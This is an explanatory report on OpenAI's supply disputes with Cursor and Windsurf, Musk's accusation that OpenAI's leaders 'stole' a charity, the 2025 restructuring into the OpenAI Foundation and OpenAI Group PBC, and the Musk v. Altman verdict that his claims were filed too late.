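Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the supply of models and increasingly compete with the startups that buy from them. They therefore want new rules barring these companies from "unjust discrimination" in price, speed or quality of service that holds back competitors. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to show that its distrust of SpaceX was reasonable and that milder safeguards would not have been enough. Current US law doesn't require a company without monopoly power to show this.

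The case for a duty to keep supplying a customer depends on how hard the supplier is to replace. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon will together spend $610 billion on capital investment in 2026, about three times as much as in 2024. Even Apple chose to use Google's models instead of building its own at that cost. A small software company that loses its supplier can't afford to build its own models.

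*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an essay that shares its title with the economic model, describes a pattern called "open early / closed late". A supplier first offers generous access, developers build their products around it, and the supplier then tightens the terms or gives outsiders worse service. According to the essay, suppliers would do this less through prices than through quality and by steering users to their own products. Cursor's experience in the autumn partly fits this pattern. It kept GPT-5.6 at the usual price but did not get GPT-6, which OpenAI supplied to GitHub Copilot.

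Yet Cursor is a poor example of the small company these proposals are meant to protect. By the time OpenAI gave notice, Cursor belonged to a company with its own leading models and one of the world's largest groups of AI data centres. Windsurf is a much better example, because it was still independent when it lost most of its direct Claude supply over who might buy it. If suppliers can do that, a startup takes a risk merely by negotiating a sale to one of them, and each supplier gains some influence over who can buy its customers.

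*Trinko* already contains the main arguments against a duty to supply competitors. Companies may invest less if they must share the results with competitors, and the competitors may invest less too if they can rely on that work. Forced negotiations can also make it easier for competitors to collude. Above all, a judge who orders a company to supply a competitor must set the price and conditions and then supervise compliance.

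That last task would be especially hard with AI models. A court would have to decide how many requests the supplier must answer and how fast, whether the customer gets each new model on the day of release, and which safety checks the customer must accept. Its decisions might be out of date within months. A duty to supply would also require a company to sell a competitor model outputs that could be used for distillation. The company's only protection would be terms that it may not trust the competitor to keep.

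Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, writes that the legal standard for refusing access to such models is uncertain, and argues that the law should mandate access only under a strict one. Competition gives some support to that caution, because a supplier that turns a customer away may lose the business to a competitor, as Anthropic's offer of more capacity to Cursor illustrates. The economic model in *The Inference Bottleneck* assumes a single dominant supplier and leaves markets with several for later work.

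A duty to give reasonable notice would be easier to enforce than a duty to deal, because a court would mainly have to check how many days' notice the supplier gave. With sixty days' notice in June 2025, Windsurf would have kept Claude until about the end of July. By then the sale to OpenAI had collapsed and Anthropic had restored access, so Windsurf's users need not have lost Claude at all. Suppliers would still need an exception for customers they catch breaking the rules, because a customer could copy many of the model's answers in sixty days.

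## What did Musk say, and what does he mean by "stole"?

Musk responded to OpenAI's announcement of the cutoff with two sentences on X early on 29 August. The first was "I couldn't care less." In the second, as PYMNTS quotes it, he called Altman and Brockman "utterly untrustworthy" and repeated that they "stole an open source nonprofit". He wrote their names as "Scam Altman" and "Greg Stockman", the second apparently a dig at Brockman's OpenAI shares, and added an insult that PYMNTS replaced with "[expletives]".

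OpenAI had accused two of Musk's companies of breaking agreements and said it could not be confident that SpaceX would behave better. Musk responded by accusing OpenAI's leaders of being untrustworthy, without denying the breaches or promising that SpaceX would keep to the terms. His accusation doesn't show that SpaceX wouldn't train Grok on OpenAI's answers, but it is relevant because outsiders can't read the Cursor contract and have to rely on OpenAI's description of it. How far to believe that description depends partly on how honest OpenAI's leaders are.

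### How "is this legal?" became "stole"

Musk had criticised OpenAI for years before he accused anyone of theft. In September 2020, when Microsoft got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he wrote on Twitter that this seemed like "the opposite of open". In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, he wrote that OpenAI had begun as an open-source nonprofit and had become a closed company that maximised profit under Microsoft's control. In his 2026 post, he repeated the description "open source nonprofit" and added the accusation that it had been stolen.

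A month later Musk asked how a nonprofit to which he had given about $100 million had become a for-profit company worth $30 billion. He added, "If this is legal, why doesn't everyone do it?" (Fortune, 2023). Altman replied on a podcast that most of what Musk said was untrue and that Microsoft did not control OpenAI or have a seat on its board. By the trial, Musk's figure for his gifts had fallen to $38 million, according to TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

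Musk first sued in a California state court at the end of February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. By December he was calling Altman "Swindly Sam", Fortune (2024) reported. The nickname suited a donor who felt deceived, since a swindler persuades a victim to hand over money. Around the trial Musk used the phrase "stealing a charity", in which the victim is the charity rather than the donor.

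Both August nicknames were in use by 28 April 2026, when Business Today's *Scam Altman, Greg Stockman* (2026) covered the start of the trial. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI CEO Sam Altman of 'Stealing a Charity'* describes a post in which Musk used them to accuse the two men of stealing a charity and profiting from the change of structure. He repeated the accusation in court. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pointed out that Musk had started no nonprofits since OpenAI, Musk replied that he thought he had started one with OpenAI, "but they stole it", as Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Live notes copied by TechYes give the wording as "but they stole the charity".

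The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late. He wrote afterwards that Altman and Brockman "did in fact enrich themselves by stealing a charity" and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He was right that the jury had not rejected the accusation, but it had not accepted it either. It answered only questions about timing, so whether the accusation was true also remained in question.

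In July, after Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, Musk accused Altman of "stealing an open source AI charity" and then taking Apple's phone technology, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI denied Apple's claims. Altman didn't argue about the charity in the replies that the press quoted. He accused Musk of selling investors on data centres in space, according to Fortune, and joked that the most reliable sign of having the best model was that "elon is obsessed with me again", according to The Next Web's *‘Scam Altman’*. Musk's post about Cursor seven weeks later, after OpenAI's notice, repeated the July accusation in almost the same words and added no new evidence.

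### Did anyone take the charity's assets?

Read literally, "stole a nonprofit" means that people took something that belonged to a charity. The victims would be the nonprofit and the public it exists to serve, rather than Musk, because donated money belongs to the charity.

To prove this accusation, Musk would have to show that the nonprofit gave up something valuable, such as technology or control of its for-profit arm, and either received too little for it or let others use it for purposes outside its charter. Showing that the nonprofit created a company would not be enough, because charities may own businesses and sell their assets at a fair price. But if a charity transfers technology worth $100 million to a new company and receives shares worth only $30 million, the other shareholders gain $70 million at its expense.

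Control of the company makes this calculation harder. No investor would pay much for the power to stop the company from releasing a dangerous product, but that power may matter more to the nonprofit's mission than its shares do. The nonprofit could therefore be rich after a restructuring and still have lost something important.

OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that Musk's donations came with no conditions, The Decoder reports. This is a good answer to a donor who claims he kept a say in how his gift was used, but a weaker one to the charge that someone misused the charity's property, because a charity must spend even an unrestricted gift on its charitable purposes.

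The harder problem for Musk was whether he had the right to sue. When he first did, Dana Brakman Reiser, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Fortune (2024) that generally only parties such as a charity's other directors or an attorney general could bring such a suit. She considered it a real concern when a nonprofit strays from its mission for private profit, but was "less sure" that Musk was the person to raise it. State officials supervise charities because the public, which stands to lose, can't easily sue for itself.

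### Did Altman and Brockman enrich themselves?

After the verdict, Musk wrote as if the enrichment and the theft were the same act, but either could have happened without the other. Outside investors could have got the charity's technology for too little money while OpenAI's executives drew ordinary salaries, or the executives could have become rich from shares in a company whose success also made the charity richer.

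The accusation holds only if Altman and Brockman personally gained from something the charity should have kept. Getting rich doesn't prove this, because a charity may pay people what their work is worth, and a company it owns may pay them partly in shares, as technology companies usually do. It would count against them if they had helped set their own pay, hidden a conflict of interest from the board, or received far more than the company needed to offer to keep them.

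The accusation may also fit Brockman better than Altman. Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, while Musk's nickname for Brockman, "Stockman", is a joke about shares. An executive can benefit in other ways, such as through investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, but Musk would have to prove each benefit separately for each man.

### Did they break a promise to Musk?

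Here Musk himself would be the injured party. He would have to show that Altman and Brockman promised him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, that he gave money because of the promise, and that they broke it without his consent. A vague shared hope would not be enough. The promise would also have to rule out keeping the nonprofit and building a for-profit company beneath it, as OpenAI later did.

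OpenAI's main reply is that Musk wanted a for-profit company too. In a December 2024 open letter, quoted by Fortune (2024), it wrote that in 2017 he "not only wanted, but actually created, a for-profit" as the proposed new structure. According to Sherwood News's summary of OpenAI's account, Musk asked to own 50 to 60 per cent of the company and to be chief executive. He told the other founders that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. His agents then registered a public benefit corporation in Delaware called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

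OpenAI chose which documents to publish while it was defending itself against a lawsuit. But a registered company is still strong evidence that Musk was ready to run OpenAI for profit in September 2017. If he was, he can hardly have believed that the founders had already ruled this out for good.

That does not rule out a later promise. After the talks failed and OpenAI remained a nonprofit, Musk might have asked for an assurance and received one. He might also have accepted a for-profit company only if he controlled it, in which case he had not agreed to a different plan. So the most useful evidence would be what Altman and Brockman told him between the end of those talks and his last donation.

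Even if it were proven that the founders made Musk a promise, that would support a smaller accusation than the one he makes. If they lied to get his money, they defrauded him of up to $38 million in donations, rather than stealing from him a company that investors now value at hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Did OpenAI drop a promise of openness?

"Open source" describes software whose code anyone may inspect, use and change, so by "open source nonprofit" Musk presumably means a nonprofit that promised to give its technology away. To show that OpenAI broke such a promise, he would need a commitment firm enough to cover its most capable models, and OpenAI's founding documents are worded more cautiously than that.

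In its December 2015 announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the nonprofit, stated that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" leave much to the directors' judgement. A reader of the announcement could reasonably have expected openness to be the normal practice, but OpenAI did not promise to publish everything.

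In private, the founders soon expected to share less. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, and at the trial Savitt questioned Musk about previously released emails on open source.

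Musk's one-word reply seriously weakens his claim that OpenAI deceived him about openness. He might say that he agreed to secrecy for safety, not for profit, and the email supports that distinction, because Sutskever was worried that an unscrupulous group would use published research to build dangerous AI. The email is also awkward for OpenAI, because Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Researchers who joined because of the public announcement, and anyone else who relied on it, have a better complaint than Musk does, because they did not know that the founders planned to become less open.

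OpenAI gave the public some warning in April 2018, two months after Musk's departure from the board. It wrote in its charter that it expected concerns about safety and security to reduce its publishing. The practice then changed in stages:

- In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released that version in November.
- In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a service and did not publish the weights.
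- In March 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, training data or training method.

Altman said that month that OpenAI had decided not to make everything open, in order to prevent "havoc", while still giving many people access to its tools. But in its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding the details because of both safety and "the competitive landscape". Musk objects to reasons like the competitive one, which Sutskever's email did not mention.

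OpenAI has since reversed some of this. In January 2025 Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. Their licence lets anyone run, change and sell them without paying OpenAI. They are "open-weight" rather than fully open source because OpenAI did not publish the data it trained them on. In October 2025 OpenAI added two related models for classifying unsafe content.

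Musk is therefore right that OpenAI had largely stopped sharing its best work. But he had agreed in advance to less openness, and the certificate allowed it. "Stole" is also the wrong word, because an organisation that keeps its own inventions secret takes nothing from anyone.

Cursor's dispute with OpenAI shows how the change helped OpenAI commercially. OpenAI could threaten to withdraw GPT-5.6 but not gpt-oss, because Cursor was free to download gpt-oss and run it on its own servers.

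## What happened to OpenAI's nonprofit?

OpenAI's nonprofit still exists and appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in assets. But in October 2025 it exchanged its earlier claim on all profits above a fixed limit for an ordinary minority stake. Much of the case that the charity lost something valuable depends on whether that exchange was fair.

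### A charity without owners

OpenAI, Inc. started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with no shareholders. Its directors controlled its research, staff and money, and had to use them for OpenAI's mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve, and for OpenAI those people are "all of humanity".

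Donations, including Musk's, paid for OpenAI's early work. But OpenAI soon wanted more money for computing power than it could raise from donors, who get no share of future profits.

### How the profit cap worked

In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower limits for later investors.

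An early investor who put in $10 million, for example, could earn at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $400 million over the years, they would keep all of it. If it came to $5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

The nonprofit's claim would therefore be worth nothing even if OpenAI became what most investors would call a spectacular success. It would pay out only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, but the founders, who were trying to build AGI, took that possibility seriously.

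The nonprofit's board also kept control of the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. In November 2023 the directors used this power to remove Altman as chief executive, but they reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Adam D'Angelo is the only director from that time who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

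### Microsoft's investments

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and in 2023 agreed to invest $10 billion more. It committed $13 billion in total and had paid $11.7 billion of that by the end of 2025, according to a Game Industry Library summary of Microsoft's accounts. In return it got a capped share of the profits and the right to use OpenAI's technology.

At the trial, Musk's side argued that the 2023 investment made OpenAI remove the caps on investors' returns, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That date is doubtful, because Muppidi's *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart*, from the months before the 2025 restructuring, describes the caps as still limiting what Microsoft and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures could earn. The 2023 agreement may have loosened the caps,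 but OpenAI's investors did not receive ordinary, uncapped shares until October 2025.

By then the caps were making it harder to raise money. Muppidi writes that they would also have kept newer backers such as SoftBank from making major gains. An investor who buys in at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars takes a large risk and will want to keep the profits if it pays off. The Statesman's *Explained* points out that the caps also complicated any plan to sell shares to the public.

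### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares and become a separate grant-making charity, with no say over how OpenAI ran the business or developed or released AI.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after reading about the plan in the news. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan because OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets in his state. Nonprofit lawyers, competitors, California charities and Musk also objected. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

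The Delaware Department of Justice says this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also credits them with several changes, though in milder terms. OpenAI's leaders had been prepared to give up the nonprofit's control, and they changed their minds while two officials who could have taken them to court were reviewing the plan. This suggests that the nonprofit's authority had been at risk.

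Before the deal closed, Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's future stake in the company would be worth more than $100 billion.

### Who owned what in October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. Investors and employees exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares, which have no upper limit on what they can earn. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the split:

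| Shareholder | Share of the company | Value at about $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but lost its exclusive rights as a cloud supplier, Fortune (2025) reported.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a price fixed in advance. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price after 15 years is more than ten times its October 2025 level. For example, with a starting price of $10 and a fixed price of $100, the Foundation would gain $100 on each share the warrant covers if the price reached $200. OpenAI has not said how many shares that is. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion.

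A quarter of the shares would not normally be enough to choose a company's whole board, but the Foundation can do so because it holds a special class of stock, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the holder of that stock the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors. The memorandum also gives the Foundation power to remove directors, but doesn't describe this power as "sole", so other shareholders may be able to remove them too. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

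### What the attorneys general demanded

Neither attorney general formally approved the deal. Each agreed not to object, provided that OpenAI accepted certain conditions. Several appear in both states' documents:

- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it.
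- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on the company's board, although he may attend its meetings. A second Foundation director had to leave the company's board within a year.
- The nonprofit can use the company's research, models and staff for its own work.

In California, OpenAI also agreed that the company needs the Foundation's written consent to sell itself or its main assets, change its mission, or create most new kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to any loss of its right to appoint directors. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, and the company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.

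These terms are stricter than the ordinary rules for a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh safety against profit. But they leave the Foundation's directors a good deal of freedom. Those directors may give up the Class N stock, and the 21 days give the attorney general time to prepare an objection but no veto. The mission-only rule applies only to safety and security, so the company's directors may consider shareholders' interests when they decide on prices or acquisitions.

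The two states also examined the price differently. In Delaware, Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser and wanted the nonprofit to get fair financial treatment. The California agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, though Bonta kept the right to act if material facts turned out to be missing. Under its terms, the agreement does not affect any other lawsuit, so it neither supports nor refutes Musk's account of what happened between 2015 and 2025.

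### The Foundation's stake in December 2026

The Foundation's stake grew in value during 2026, although its percentage fell. In February, OpenAI announced a funding round that valued it at $730 billion before the new money, The Decoder (2026) reported. The round eventually raised $122 billion, bringing the valuation to $852 billion, according to Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain*.

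If all $122 billion bought new shares, the earlier shareholders kept 730/852 of the company, or about 86 per cent. The Foundation's 26 per cent would then have become about 22 per cent, worth roughly $190 billion. OpenAI valued the stake at "over $180 billion" in February. The Decoder wrote that the Foundation might sell several billion dollars of shares in the round, but it is unclear whether it did.

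By the same calculation, Microsoft's stake should have fallen from 27 to about 23 per cent, but the leaked table lists it as 26.79 per cent, worth $228 billion. Microsoft may have bought more shares, but an outsider reconstructed the table, so the figure more likely combines Microsoft's old percentage with the new valuation.

At the trial in May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said the nonprofit owned about a quarter of the company, and Musk's side valued OpenAI at $800 billion. A quarter of that is $200 billion, close to the estimate above.

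OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June, when its valuation was still about $852 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). In October it cut the target for a further private funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). No known source gives the Foundation's exact stake in early December. A reasonable estimate is about 22 per cent, worth $180 billion to $190 billion at the last reported valuation, but an OpenAI listing could change that value by tens of billions in a day.

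The $167 billion figure comes from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which the New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's breakdown of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant, which has value today because the share price, though far below the target, might still reach it by 2040.

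### What the Foundation has spent

The Foundation has given away very little of this so far, although its spending rose sharply in 2026. In 2024, before the restructuring, the nonprofit gave $7.6 million in grants, according to OpenAI's tax return. In 2025 it gave about $41 million. Nearly all of that, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations in the United States, an average of about $195,000 each, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

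In March 2026 the Foundation promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, Associated Press). By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The money is for medical research, the effects of AI on jobs, and what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning protection against harm from AI. OpenAI has also announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, but it set no deadline at the time.

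A billion dollars is about 0.6 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion. US law generally requires a private foundation, the usual form for a charity funded by one fortune, to pay out about 5 per cent of its investments each year, which for the Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* Aprill also raises concerns about some current rules for both kinds of charity.

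The Foundation has spent little partly because almost all of its wealth is in shares that it can't easily sell until OpenAI is listed, and because it had to build a staff from almost nothing. Inside Philanthropy noted that in June 2026 the Foundation still had no executive director. These are good reasons for a slow first year, but they will be less persuasive once it can easily sell its shares.

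### Did the charity gain or lose?

Taylor (2025) argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the charity gained, because the Foundation now has a direct path to large resources before AGI arrives and its stake grows with the company. The change in assets on the nonprofit's tax filing seems to support him but exaggerates the gain. The nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and $167 billion at the end, but in January it already controlled OpenAI and had a claim on its profits above the caps. Most of the apparent increase comes from replacing those hard-to-value rights with shares that have a price.

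Critics point out that the nonprofit once had a claim on all profits above the caps, and that its board alone controlled OpenAI, with no shareholders to consider. Molo told the jury that the result was like a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. That comparison assumes the nonprofit has lost control of the business, but OpenAI says the nonprofit still controls it.

Whether the nonprofit came out ahead financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps of all investors and employees totaled $1 trillion. The table ignores the warrant and any later fall in the Foundation's percentage.

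| OpenAI's total value to its backers and the nonprofit | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

On these assumptions, the new arrangement is better for the charity until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion, and the old one is better after that. If the caps added up to $2 trillion, the turning point would be $2.7 trillion. The warrant is meant to compensate the Foundation in the most successful outcomes, but if OpenAI issues no new shares, it pays nothing below $5 trillion. So there could be a wide range of outcomes in which OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in the world and the charity gets much less than it would have under the 2019 arrangement.

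Defenders can answer that the table uses the same value for OpenAI under both structures. If investors would not have put in $122 billion under the caps, OpenAI might never have reached the values at which the old claim paid anything. That is a strong argument for giving up the caps, but it doesn't show that 26 per cent was the right price. OpenAI says independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. No known public document shows how they arrived at 26 per cent or what the caps added up to, so outsiders can't check the figure.

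The dispute over control is mainly about whether the nonprofit will use its legal powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls its control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The overlap between the boards supports his view. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. Other charities have raised similar worries about the Foundation's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

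OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", in which two boards pull the company in different directions. Jennings thought that the conditions reinforced the "guardrails" on the technology and gave safety priority. Her position is reasonable on legal powers, since a committee that can halt a release is more than critics of most AI companies could hope for. But Weissman asks whether the nonprofit would overrule the company when that was expensive, and a board made up almost entirely of the company's own directors is poorly placed to do so. In June 2026 Kolter was still the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board. It is unclear whether a second had joined him by the October deadline.

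If the Foundation accepted too little, the difference went to the holders of the other 74 per cent. They include Microsoft, later investors, and employees with shares. Those employees include Brockman but not Altman.

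## What did the court decide about Musk's claim?

The court dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. It did not decide whether anyone had wronged the charity, but the jury rejected Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing.

### The claims that reached trial

The case is *Musk v. Altman*, No. 4:24-cv-04722, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The 83-page complaint (Musk, 2024) is dated 5 August 2024, and that date turned out to be the most important thing in it.

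Musk brought 26 claims, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the three that sought money for the nonprofit because Musk had no standing, meaning no legal right to sue on its behalf. In March 2025 she also refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She wrote that it was still "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She still offered an early trial on that claim because of the public interest at stake.

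By April 2026 four claims against OpenAI's side remained: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and two kinds of fraud. Musk dropped the fraud claims two days before the trial opened, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He therefore no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had deceived him. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, lists who faced each of the remaining claims:

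| Claim | Defendants | What Musk had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation | They used gifts made for a specific charitable purpose for something else |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group PBC | They gained at another's expense in a way the law should reverse |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | Microsoft knew of the breach and substantially helped it along |

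The charity that Musk said Altman and Brockman had stolen was thus one of the defendants.

### What Musk asked for

In January 2026 Musk asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, calculated the range. According to OpenAI, Wazzan multiplied the company's current value by the nonprofit's share, then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. For example, if the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit owned 26 per cent and Musk deserved credit for half of that, the result would be $65 billion. The last step matters most, because it turns $38 million in gifts into a claim on a large part of OpenAI's success.

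Wazzan, Musk's only damages expert, said under questioning before the trial that the nonprofit had received all of the OpenAI gains he had calculated. Musk's January request would therefore have moved tens of billions of dollars from the charity to Musk. Wazzan had not calculated any gains for Altman or Brockman.

Musk changed the request on 7 April, three weeks before the trial, so that the money would go to the nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026) reported that he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring. According to OpenAI's filing, he wanted the court to keep supervising the company's product releases and fundraising as well.

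The new request fitted his accusation much better, but OpenAI replied that Musk was again suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already said he could not do. It also argued that California law lets only a director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director. As a donor, Musk had a better argument for standing if he claimed the money himself, but then he would be asking a charity to pay the world's richest man.

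Reports of the verdict give three different sums for Musk's claim. The Daily Journal gives $134 billion, the top of Wazzan's range. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives $150 billion, and Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* gives more than $180 billion. No known report explains the two higher figures. OpenAI's rising value may account for them, because Wazzan's method starts from that value. But if he used the October 2025 value of about $500 billion, scaling his top figure to the May 2026 value of $852 billion would give about $228 billion, which matches neither.

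### How the jury reached its verdict

Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial in two. A jury would first advise her on whether the defendants were liable, and she would then decide on remedies herself. The jury's verdict would not bind her, but she had said she would accept it.

The trial opened on 27 April. A jury of six women and three men heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May, and that the judge announced at 10:23 that they had a verdict. The judge had begun hearing testimony on remedies while the jury deliberated, and Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour.

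After a three-week trial, the jurors took less than two hours to reach a verdict. They had little left to decide once they agreed on the dates. They answered yes to Questions 1 and 3 of the eight on the verdict form, finding that the time limit barred the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims. The form's instructions were then to skip the rest.

The questions they skipped included OpenAI's two other defences, laches and unclean hands. Laches is an unreasonable delay in suing that harms the other side. Unclean hands can defeat a claimant who behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI based that defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed along with the charitable trust claim, because Musk could no longer pursue the breach he accused Microsoft of assisting.

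Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and dismissed all three claims from the bench. Some summaries make the result sound broader than it was. For example, MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) says the verdict was that OpenAI and its leaders "did not breach" the trust, but the jury left that question blank.

### The three-year deadline

The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit. Counting back from 5 August 2024 puts the cutoff at 5 August 2021. Musk's claim would be on time if the harm happened after that date or, under the discovery rule, if it happened earlier without his knowing.

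*How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) quotes the test for the discovery rule. Musk must not have known of facts "that would have caused a reasonable person to suspect" the harm, and he must have been unable to discover it with reasonable diligence. This means a donor with grounds for suspicion can't wait for proof before suing.

| Date | Event | Before or after the deadline? |
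|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk stops his quarterly gifts of $5 million | Before |
| By 2019 | Musk has received the terms of the proposed capped-profit company | Before |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Before |
| September 2020 | Musk writes that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" | Before |
| 2020 | Musk stops paying OpenAI's office rent | Before |
| 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more | After |

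OpenAI argued that the first five rows settled the matter. The gifts had ended, the for-profit company was public knowledge, and Musk had complained about it to millions of people. Microsoft's lawyers relied on the same evidence. "We had his own words in his own tweet," one of them, John Jurata, told The American Lawyer (2026).

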